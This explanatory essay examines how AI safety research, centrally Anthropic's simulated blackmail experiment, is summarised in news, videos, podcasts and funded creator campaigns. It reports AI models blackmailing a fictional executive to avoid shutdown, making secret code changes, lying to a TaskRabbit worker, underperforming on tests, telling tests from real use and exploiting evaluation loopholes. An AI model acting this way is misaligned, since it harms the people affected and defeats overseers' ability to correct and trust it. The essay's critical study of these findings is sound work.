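### Checking whether the finding still holds

The models in the study are now old. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. A summary that says in the present tense that Claude blackmails people to avoid shutdown is therefore out of date, at least for this test.

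It would also be wrong to report that Anthropic has solved the problem. A longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains how a model can pass the test without becoming generally safer. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike the training examples it still misbehaved far more often than later models.

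The researchers then looked for training that would carry over to new situations. They tried several kinds on an older model and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, including one for blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. This result is better evidence of a general improvement because those conversations looked nothing like the tests.

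All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models, and the company concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own. For other developers, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new kinds of misconduct, including secret changes to code, in simulations of newer models from six companies. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

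### Writing the headline and asking an author

Writers who start with the headline tend to choose facts to fit it. If they leave it until the end, they can make it the shortest statement that the text supports. Here is a summary of the blackmail experiment with the headline written last.

> **In a test with few ways out, AI models blackmailed a fictional executive**
>
> In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 AI models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model read emails showing that it faced shutdown and that an executive was having an affair. The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could keep its goal only by doing harm. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a blackmail message in 96% of runs, and three other models did so in about 80%. When the researchers told Claude not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs.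 The researchers had not seen this behaviour in real use. Anthropic reports that its newer models no longer blackmail in this test, but says it cannot rule out other failures.

That takes about 130 words, so lack of space is a poor reason to drop the main caveat. The headline would probably attract fewer clicks than one about murder.

The writer should then send the whole text, including the headline, to one of the paper's authors and ask whether anything in it is false or misleading. Authors can also add context. VentureBeat's reporter interviewed Wright and Aengus Lynch, an outside researcher on the study. Lynch explained that permission barriers stop most current systems from taking such actions. Nolan asked Anthropic for comment outside working hours and had no immediate reply, and her article doesn't mention these barriers.

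An author's approval doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate. VentureBeat's article still says that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions", and an author may like that kind of sentence. Anthropic also sells one of the products it tested and competes with the companies that make the others. For a finding this contentious, it is worth taking an extra day to have someone who doubts the finding read the summary too.

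### How a news report and a video told it

Drew Spartz posts videos about AI safety on his YouTube channel, Species. He told a gathering of creators that his video about Anthropic's experiment flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He had found the material for the new title deep in the company's paper.

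The transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) appears to be of this video, but it does not name the channel. The table compares it with Nolan's report.

| Detail of the study | Nolan's report | The video |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its staff were fictional | Kept | Blurred: mentions a "scenario" and a "sting operation" but never calls the people fictional |
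| The models had only two real choices | Kept, with a quotation | Dropped: calls the prompts "totally neutral" |
| Blackmail rates | Kept for five models, with the wrong minimum | Kept: "over 95%" for two models, "around 80%" for others |
| An instruction reduced blackmail to 37% | Dropped | Kept |
| The rate depended on whether the model thought the situation was real | Dropped | Kept, but says the rate "rose to 55%" without explaining that this was a different version |
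| The server-room scenario was "extremely contrived" | Kept | Dropped, though the scenario takes up much of the story |
| Researchers had not seen this in real use | Partly kept: says current models are not in a position to do it | Dropped: stresses that these are models people use every day |
| Added material | The May test, run together with the June one | "Sociopathic", "murderous", and a long explanation of why AI might resist shutdown |

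The video keeps more of the study's numbers than the news report does. It also quotes from the models' written reasoning and explains why a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, which is more theory than most news stories include. Its main fault is that it denies the condition the headline result depends on.

Spartz also provided a reference list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, which gives a source and a time stamp for 25 statements in the video. More outreach groups should do this, because it lets sceptical viewers check the claims. Checking them reveals a problem in the first ten seconds of the video. The opening statement, that an AI blackmailed an employee to avoid shutdown, rests on Fortune's report of the May test. The narrator then says that the researchers "didn't even hint at it", but according to Fortune, the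 May testers prompted the model to think about the long term.

The list cites the appendix to the June study for its claim about hints. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the study's supplementary material, apparently the same document, to argue the opposite. According to the critique, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in that material that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. "Neutral" might fairly mean that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but not that the scenario didn't steer them towards it.

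Both titles have faults. "Blackmailed a Researcher" is wrong, since the target was an invented executive. "Murder" refers to something in the study, but there was no real person to kill. FOX 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, also leads with the deaths, though the article quotes the researchers' explanation that they had "closed off ethical options".

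Spartz's account suggests that changing the title made an enormous difference, but he had no comparison with the old title left up, and other people were also spreading the video. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer plays the video to his audience and comments on it. When the narrator asks why every major model behaves this way, the streamer answers that "every major model wants to continue to exist". One streamer's reaction doesn't show how other viewers understood the video, but the conclusion he drew is the claim that the experiment supports least.

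### Where the exaggeration starts

Summerfield and colleagues think some of the exaggeration begins in the research itself. They reviewed studies of AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, and compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Researchers studying ape language had remarkable stories, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" after seeing a swan. Reporters loved these stories, the researchers were devoted to their animals, and few people counted how often an ape produced nonsense. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed all the signs in recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, including the unimpressive ones. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it.

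Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing comparison groups, vague theories and language that credits models with beliefs and desires. Their clearest example of a story exaggerated through retelling is about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The model is said to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. OpenAI has not published the full prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. The story later appeared in a New York Times article on how AI could destroy humanity.

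Missing comparisons are harder for a summary writer to spot. In one study, researchers told a model to answer some questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities from safety testers, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest retelling such experiments with a harmless cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them, which nobody would consider a threat. A writer can try the same substitution on any alarming result to see how much of its interest comes from the menacing story.

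The blackmail study holds up better against this criticism than some of the others. Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, and Claude still did so in 37% of runs after an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage. Simple obedience can't explain that, but role-play might. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, and Anthropic's later work partly supports this view. Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories tend to do. In one such test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

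Anthropic is right to still treat the behaviour as a real failure of its safety training, because a system that acts out a villain while connected to a company's email can do the same damage as one that means it. But the two explanations call for different remedies and need to be summarised differently, and neither fits the claim that "the AI wanted to live".

Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk from scheming could be serious, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible. They accept that the field moves fast and that researchers must sometimes publish before every control experiment is done, but they think it now favours speed too much. Waiting does less harm in outreach, and a summary published a week after the paper can include what the critics found.

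Much of the language a careful writer would want to change comes from the researchers, so a writer who copies a paper faithfully can still tell readers more about a machine's mind than the experiment established. The blackmail study describes models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", and Nolan quotes the researchers' statement that the models "calculated it as the optimal path".

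It isn't clear that such wording changes readers' opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version used humanlike language, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which the other replaced with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

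Hou and colleagues found evidence that the humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit rival hypotheses. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their views did shift, so the questions could detect a change. These readers also began to use more humanlike language about AI. The experiment covered a single sitting, and Hou and colleagues do not rule out an effect from years of exposure to humanlike language.

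A summary can therefore say "the model sent a threatening email", which is more accurate than "the AI decided to blackmail him", probably without becoming much less persuasive. The plainer wording may be harder to understand, though. Of the 200 people assigned the plainer articles about chatbot technology, 38 failed the reading test, compared with 25 of the 200 assigned the humanlike version. That difference could be due to chance, but removing every human verb can make prose stiff, and accurate wording is of little use if readers misunderstand it.

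### Other written forms

Research also reaches the public in forms other than a prose summary of one study, and the same conditions get lost in different places in those forms.

The simplest method is to quote the original and add commentary. When Anthropic published the May test, the software developer Simon Willison copied the passage about blackmail onto his blog and remarked that the document was "so much fun". The passage also mentions a further instruction that the testers gave the model, so his post kept a condition that the Species video left out. But his readers need to be comfortable with the original wording, which includes words such as "exfiltrate".

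Another form puts a plain account beside the technical one, as FLI's 2015 grant pages did with the rocket comparison and the abstract. Anthropic similarly published a short post and a longer version of the research on newer models. The main text of the short post says that Claude's perfect scores began with Haiku 4.5 and that Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test's. Only the longer version adds that Haiku 4.5 had too, which readers of the short post could easily miss.

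A grade is the shortest form of public summary. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rates nine companies in six areas, based on assessments by an independent panel of technical and governance experts. FLI publishes the index twice a year and issues the results as a full report, a two-page summary and an online scorecard. It says it wants to make safety practices comparable and create "reputational pressure" on the companies.

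No company scored above a C+ in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July. The index uses American university grades, which the Future of Life Institute converts to numbers from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
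| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |

Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Readers know grades from school, so they understand these results immediately, and reporters can turn them into a headline more easily than other forms of summary.

Letter grades also hide some differences between scores and exaggerate others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart. If the index uses the usual American boundaries, where a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. A slightly different judgement by one reviewer might then have changed either grade. A single overall grade also doesn't show which of the six areas a company neglected.

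Ranks can also mislead because a company can climb the table while its own promises get weaker, if its rivals do worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, even though the reviewers thought it had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, as had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers learn more about what changed from the Axios headline, which covers the retreat from commitments, than from eWeek's, which gives the C+.

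The grades combine technical assessment with governance and transparency, so a company may be able to improve its grade by publishing a policy without changing how its models behave. As eWeek points out, the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Reading Anthropic's C+ as a grade for Claude is the same kind of mistake the editor made in turning a share of runs into a share of models.

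FLI calls the index impartial but also campaigns for a prohibition on the superintelligence that several of the graded companies are trying to build. The independent panel only partly resolves that conflict, because someone still has to decide which practices count and how much, and a critic of FLI will examine those choices first. An outreach team that quotes the letter grades should give the numerical scores beside them and link to the full report's chapters on the choice of indicators, the collection of evidence and the grading.

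## Interviewing researchers on podcasts

The writer of a summary decides which of a paper's caveats to keep. In a long interview, the researcher can explain the reasoning behind a claim, and a good host can find out how firmly the researcher believes it.

Filan interviewed Anthony Aguirre, FLI's director, for about 20 minutes. Aguirre also founded the forecasting site Metaculus, and Filan asked how useful it had been to FLI. "Surprisingly little," Aguirre answered, because decisions hardly ever depend on whether something is 70% or 80% likely. Filan objected that the difference between 10% and 90% might matter. Aguirre agreed, and recalled that Metaculus had rated war in Ukraine more likely than most people did and that some users had left the country because of the forecast. He added that such surprises were rare. In this four-minute exchange, Aguirre qualified his claim in a way that few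 organisations would in an annual report.

Speech is less good at conveying exact information. In the same interview, Aguirre would not spell out the acronym of a policy group that FLI's sister foundation had launched, because he expected to get it wrong, and Filan asked about a position paper he admitted he had not read. These slips did no harm, but a guest who half-remembers a blackmail rate can mislead people as badly as a headline, and listeners can't glance back to check which cases the rate covers. Newcomers also have to listen for an hour before they know whether the subject interests them.

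### The Future of Life Institute Podcast

Between 2015 and 12 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute released 269 episodes of its podcast, totalling about 310 hours, with a median length of 65 minutes. Many episodes are unrelated to AI. In autumn 2019 it ran a 27-part series on climate change, which helps explain why that year had the most episodes, at 55.

Lucas Perry hosted the Future of Life Institute's podcast until early 2022, when he interviewed the philosopher David Chalmers about virtual reality for an hour and 42 minutes and Anthropic's Daniela and Dario Amodei for two hours. The podcast returned in October 2022 after a seven-month gap, with shorter episodes on narrower subjects. The institute released 13 by the end of that year with seven guests, four of whom appeared two or three weeks in a row. Gus Docker is the current host.

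The titles have changed too. All 13 of those episodes had plain titles such as "Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence". Of the 20 episodes released between November 2025 and June 2026, 15 have titles that begin with "How", "Why" or "What", and many state a conclusion, as in "Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics". Titles that state a conclusion probably attract more listeners, but those listeners read the conclusion before hearing any argument for it.

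The Future of Life Institute's labels do not show how much of its podcast is about research. In one edition of its archive, it filed 103 items under "AI", 13 under "AI Research" and seven under "AI Policy", and the labels overlap. The table below instead sorts those 20 recent episodes by the main subject of their descriptions and chapters.

| Main subject | Episodes | Share | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
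| Technical safety research | 3 | 15% | Ammann, Kidd, Prunkl |
| Policy, campaigning and company accountability | 7 | 35% | Adler, Aguirre, Bullock, Johnston, Koch, Miotti, Toscano |
| Effects on work, medicine and relationships | 5 | 25% | Boine, Cheng, Javorsky (twice), Stein |
| General risk and the long-term future | 5 | 25% | Ang, Duvenaud, MacAskill, Sourbut, Wildeford |

Some of these placings are debatable. The technical research row would have four episodes instead of three if it included Steven Adler's, since he used to do safety research at OpenAI and discussed the limits of testing. It would have only two without Ryan Kidd's episode, more than half of which is about careers and MATS, the training programme for safety researchers that he helps to run. None of the three descriptions in the row mentions a particular experiment.

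The mix suits a campaigning organisation. Between March and June 2026, just after FLI launched its advertisements about children and families, Docker interviewed three people about AI companions or family life. The timing may be a coincidence, since many other people had the same worries. The podcast has also featured Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, who work for FLI, and Oly Sourbut, who works for its sister foundation. One of Javorsky's two episodes is a reading of her essay on AI and cancer, and lasts two hours and 43 minutes.

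### Other shows and other hosts

Listeners interested in the research itself would do better with AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which Filan launched in December 2020. Filan interviews researchers about their papers and tries to draw out why they wrote them and how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The show had 62 episodes by May 2026 (Filan, *AXRP*), fewer than a quarter as many as FLI's podcast.

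Nathan Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution* is a general show about AI that includes interviews with safety researchers. FLI has republished at least two of its episodes, the one with Kidd and one with Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. FLI lists research on training less deceptive models among the topics of the Gleave episode, which is closer to laboratory work than most of what Docker covers.

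The three shows also have different funding. FLI produces its own podcast, and grants and listeners' donations pay for AXRP. Castbox's listing for the *Cognitive Revolution* episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* shows a sponsor's message in the introduction. Each arrangement could influence whom a host invites, though there is no evidence that any has.

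A host who knows the research can ask about what a paper leaves out, but may forget how little the audience knows. Filan guards against this by starting with the basics. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), he first asks Barnes what METR is. She co-founded the organisation, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute credits Docker with "thoughtful curiosity" and does not mention technical training. Curiosity may be more useful than training on a show with guests from law, economics and child development.

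A host needs to press the guest as well as know the subject. When Aguirre called for a licensing system for advanced AI, Filan asked what a developer would have to do to get a licence. This made Aguirre give specifics: a disinterested third party would do or check the safety tests before release, and a bad result would have consequences. But when Aguirre compared people trying to control a superintelligence to ten kindergartners trying to control a chief executive, Filan let him move on. A critic would have asked whether the comparison holds, since the kindergartners did not build the chief executive.

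Critics are scarce on FLI's show. None of the 20 recent episode descriptions presents a guest as doubting that advanced AI is a grave danger, or as opposing the ban on superintelligence that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued for in February. Peter Wildeford disputed the view that AI is a "normal technology", but no guest defended it. FLI has sometimes chosen a wider range of guests. In the autumn of 2025 it interviewed Maya Ackerman, who runs an AI company and thinks that alignment can make models less creative. Interviewing an opponent would cost FLI no more than interviewing an ally, and would let listeners judge whether its case holds up against objections.

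A podcast is easier to check when its producer publishes a transcript and sources with the audio. AXRP provides full transcripts with time stamps and links to the papers, and Filan posts the transcripts to the forum LessWrong, where readers can object. The transcripts can be long. GreaterWrong estimates that it takes 107 minutes to read the episode on AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave. That post received ten comments, and several others received none.

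80,000 Hours offers a shorter introduction, publishing its own interview with Barnes with a transcript, a summary and selected excerpts. The summary, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, defines METR's main measurement in one sentence: models at that time had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert an hour. That task length was doubling every seven months, so the figure was soon out of date, but a reader can still see exactly what it measured.

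FLI provides chapters and brief notes for each episode, which opens with a preview of about a minute. The notes seem hastily written, since those for Adler's episode spell his first name two ways. Previews and short clips can mislead, as headlines can, because an editor who picks the most striking minute may leave out a qualification the guest adds right after it.

### One episode and the report behind it

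On 17 April 2026 FLI released a 54-minute interview with Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria, about why tests of AI systems lag behind the systems. Prunkl was one of two lead writers of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

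The show notes for the Future of Life Institute's episode *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up* give a fair outline of the subject in three ideas that are easy to follow. AI systems solve hard problems in coding and mathematics but fail at simple tasks. Tests before release often miss how a system behaves once people use it. Developers therefore need several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses.

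The written version explains more precisely why testing is difficult. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. As examples of uneven abilities, they write that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. FLI's notes omit these details. Prunkl may have given them on air, but FLI's page has no transcript.

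The interview also differs from the report in how much attention each subject gets. The table compares the length of each interview chapter with the number of pages the report has on the nearest subject.

| Subject | Interview | Report |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems can do | 10 minutes | 6 pages |
| Difficulties of testing and managing risk | 11 minutes | 8 pages |
| Human autonomy, loss of skills and AI companions | 17 minutes | 7 pages |
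| Safeguards | 8 minutes | 12 pages |
| Loss of control over AI | 5 minutes | 8 pages |

Prunkl and Docker spent about 11 minutes, or about a fifth of the episode, on AI testing, the subject in its title, even counting the chapter on funding for evaluation. The longest chapter is on authenticity and AI companions. Loss of control, the danger that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on, got less than five minutes, yet the institute filed the episode under "Existential Risk".

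The title also makes a slightly stronger claim than the report. Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", which leaves open whether evaluators could catch up with more money or better methods.

Listeners to an interview with one author of a collective work may not be able to tell when the guest goes beyond the text. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, but Prunkl was free to go further in conversation. The host can solve this by asking, "Is that in the report, or is it your own view?" This is particularly useful on a show owned by an organisation that wants superintelligence prohibited, since the audience might otherwise take the guest's authority as support for the organisation's policy.

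Anyone who wanted to check had to search for the report. The episode's last chapter is called "Where to read report", but the only guest-related link in FLI's notes goes to Prunkl's personal website. FLI could have added a link to the report, and page numbers beside the chapters, in a few minutes.

FLI returned to the subject on 17 July with *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* (2026), an interview with David Manheim, who specialises in evaluation methods. According to FLI, he discussed unclear reporting, developers who train models to pass a particular test, and tests on which models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Listeners who heard both episodes would know much more about evaluation than those who heard only the first, though the titles might leave them thinking that evaluation is useless.

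### What is known about listeners

FLI has published less about its audience than 11 years of broadcasting might suggest. The notes to Perry's last episodes linked to an online feedback form, but FLI does not appear to have released any results. FLI's website quotes several admiring reviews, most of them undated and some naming Perry, who no longer hosts the show. The podcast's page on the app Castbox has a handful of comments. One person complained that the show interviewed few women and fewer people of colour, and another asked a guest to use less jargon.

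AXRP (2023) asked its audience to take a short survey about their careers and how the podcast could serve them better. The survey's results do not seem to be public.

The best available evidence comes from an earlier survey by AXRP's host, who had others promote it so that respondents would not know it was his. He asked people which AI alignment resources, such as books, courses and podcasts, they had spent more than half an hour with, and how useful each had been on a scale from 0 to 4. Ninety-nine people gave usable ratings. The 80,000 Hours podcast and AXRP both averaged 2.6, between "moderately" and "very" useful, but far more respondents had listened to 80,000 Hours. FLI's podcast was also listed but was not in the top group on any published measure.

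The respondents also rated how likely they were to recommend each resource to others, with 4 meaning a probability of at least 80%. These are the scores from people paid to do technical alignment research:

| Resource | Recommend to a fellow professional | Recommend to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Rob Miles's explanatory videos | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.4 or lower | 3.1 |

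Only 30 survey respondents were in that group, and fewer had used any one resource, so small differences mean little. But the gap between AXRP's two scores is large, and it fits the format, because a detailed discussion of a paper suits people who might have read the paper. Filan wrote that he was disappointed, because he had hoped to help people explore research they did not yet know.

Nearly all the respondents were already interested in AI alignment, so their ratings are not evidence of how a podcast affects the general public. The survey also had no question about whether a podcast had brought anyone into the field, and there appears to be no published evidence that FLI's podcast or AXRP did. Training programmes such as MATS could help investigate this by asking applicants what first interested them in AI safety and whether they had listened to any of these shows before then.

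## Paying creators and running campaigns

People who listen to a safety researcher for an hour are usually already interested in AI. To reach everyone else, organisations give grants to creators, who make videos, podcasts or posts for their own audiences. The organisations also sponsor individual videos and buy advertisements.

A grant-maker picks the creator and the subject, but the creator usually writes the script. A sponsor pays for one video and can negotiate its content, sources and call to action. The creator can refuse, and has good reason to if the deal would annoy regular viewers. An advertiser writes every word and chooses who sees the advertisement and how often. But viewers know that an advertisement is meant to persuade them, while they may not realise that a presenter they have followed for years is trying to persuade them on behalf of a client.

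### Grants and training for creators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began paying creators in 2025. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* page invites applications from people who have a following or an idea for reaching a new audience, and FLI is especially interested in those who would discuss AI safety regularly. Examples of work it might fund include YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a podcast for general listeners and a newsletter that explains new safety papers. Only the newsletter is expressly about research.

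Creators who receive a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) must disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", so they choose the wording and where to put it. The terms do not mention script approval. FLI has more influence earlier, when it decides whom to fund. In September 2026 it announced that it would prioritise content about harmful incidents, about losing control of advanced AI, and about the industry's "race-to-replace" and a more "pro-human path". Applicants could easily guess from this which conclusions FLI would like, so FLI would not have to edit scripts to get them.

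Ben Cumming of FLI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. At that rate, the $8 million that FLI put into American advertising in 2026 would fund the accelerator for more than six years.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also paid for creative work through a grant and a contest. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) page records a $250,000 grant to engage "storytellers" to cover AI safety in mass media. Its newsletter issue *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies* announced a $100,000 creative contest on the theme "Keep the Future Human". A contest's organiser sets the theme and picks the winners but has no say while the entrants are working.

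The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried a songwriting contest in autumn 2026, with $25,000 in prizes. It gave the $15,000 first prize to a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. A song about building something that humans can no longer control, which is much closer to the subject of safety research, won $3,000. Bosko Kante, whose organisation ran the contest with CAIS, said that listeners who had never read a safety report "understood exactly what's at stake", though this was his impression from the final concert.

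The Frame Fellowship trains creators and gives them funding, studio space and mentors. Its first cohort, from January to March 2026, brought 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, to San Francisco for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The organisers counted more than 260 pieces of content and estimated over 7 million views, or about 27,000 for each piece on average. They published this estimate while raising money for a second cohort. One follower could account for dozens of the views, so the number of people reached may be much smaller.

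The best argument for the fellowship may be the variety of people it reaches. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and lived for years in London, told The Inquirer that "being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room." She talks about AI mainly in relation to jobs, and about 70% of her TikTok audience are women.

The fellowship also connects creators with organisations that want to pay them. Sixty per cent of the first cohort later received funding or contracts from groups including FLI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. The second cohort, 14 people who started in September 2026, includes several who each work directly with one organisation. One is translating CAIS's research for the public, and another is helping the training programme MATS attract more applicants. Working directly with an organisation should give creators easier access to researchers who can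 correct their mistakes. But a creator who spends ten weeks promoting an organisation's work is doing much the same job as its press officer, so the audience should know about the arrangement.

MIRI helped fund a much looser programme, a bootcamp held in July 2026 at a conference centre in Berkeley. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived there rent-free on condition that each posted a short video every day. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, named after the bootcamp, reports that videos had to last at least 15 seconds and could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave.

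If everyone had finished the bootcamp, it would have produced about 1,800 videos. Asking for that many is a quick way to find out who is good at making them. But a daily deadline leaves little time to read a paper or question its author, and the accuracy rule seems to allow honest mistakes.

### Sponsored videos

ControlAI has had far more YouTube views by paying creators than through its own channel. The channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

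Those figures are also high for sponsored videos. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) cites a count of 65,759 such videos in the first half of 2025, with 19.1 billion views in total, or about 290,000 each. ControlAI's two examples got five or six times as many, but they may be its biggest successes. The Inquirer does not give the fees, so the figures do not show the cost per minute watched.

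ControlAI paid for a place in SciShow, a programme its viewers already liked. Sponsorship can therefore work much faster than building a channel. But the views are weak evidence of public interest in AI risk, because most of those viewers would probably have watched an episode on another subject instead.

A sponsor can greatly influence the content. ControlAI worked with Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, on a video about how today's chatbots could lead to systems capable of killing everyone. According to *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, channel writer Arthur Frost and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti adapted the script from *The Compendium*, a text arguing that AI poses an extinction risk. ControlAI also gave "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration".

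This kind of collaboration should prevent some technical mistakes, because someone who knows the argument checks each draft. It does less to expose weaknesses in the argument. An outside researcher who doubts the sponsor's conclusion could review the script for those weaknesses, and the fee would be small compared with the cost of an animated film.

### How much research the campaigns contain

Mass campaigns have less room for explanation than a sponsored video, and most leave research out.

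| Campaign | Organiser | What it asks for | Research in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None: the preamble lists concerns |
| Protect What's Human, February 2026 | FLI | "Regulate AI" | None in the scripts quoted in the press |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition backed by FLI | Human control, company accountability, child protection and limits on monopolies | None in the main principles |
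| Team Human, October 2026 | Online creators, with support from CAIS | A global slowdown through international agreements | A few links to experts' statements, and one creator's mention of a real incident |
| Do Not Accept, November 2026 | MIRI | Public refusal of the race to superintelligence | None in the film, according to a critic |

Almost 65,000 people signed the superintelligence statement in its first weeks, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Its preamble lists dangers ranging from lost jobs to extinction but does not explain how any of them would happen. Petitions normally leave out such explanations, and a longer text would have made it harder to get both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign.

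The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration deliberately left out people from the AI industry who had taken part in earlier petitions, according to *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of Cuthbertson's (2026) report for the Independent. Some signatories of FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause had later started their own AI ventures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* instead displays the logos of 42 organisations, including unions, religious groups and campaigns against AI. One is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president, Merve Hickok, has criticised the polarising effect of money on both sides. She evidently doesn't think endorsing the demands commits her to the rest of the campaign.

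A poll released with the declaration found that 80% of American voters wanted humans to stay in charge of AI and wanted AI developers to be more accountable. Few people would object to either aim in the abstract, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

FLI's advertisements are vaguer than the declaration. Combs reports that in one of them, a narrator wonders whether young people will still think for themselves and calls for the public to have a voice in decisions about AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.AI after her son's suicide and later settled, took a prominent role in the campaign. Her story involves a documented harm, but it supports rules for chatbots more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

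#### Team Human

Team Human began on 3 October 2026. Its founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, who runs the Species channel. Team Human's leaders include more than 60 creators, according to *AISN #83* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Some of these creators made videos asking followers to sign a statement that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it". CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

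The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure is a sum of subscriptions, so it counts some people many times and does not measure how many have signed. Two channels, Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, account for about a third of the total.

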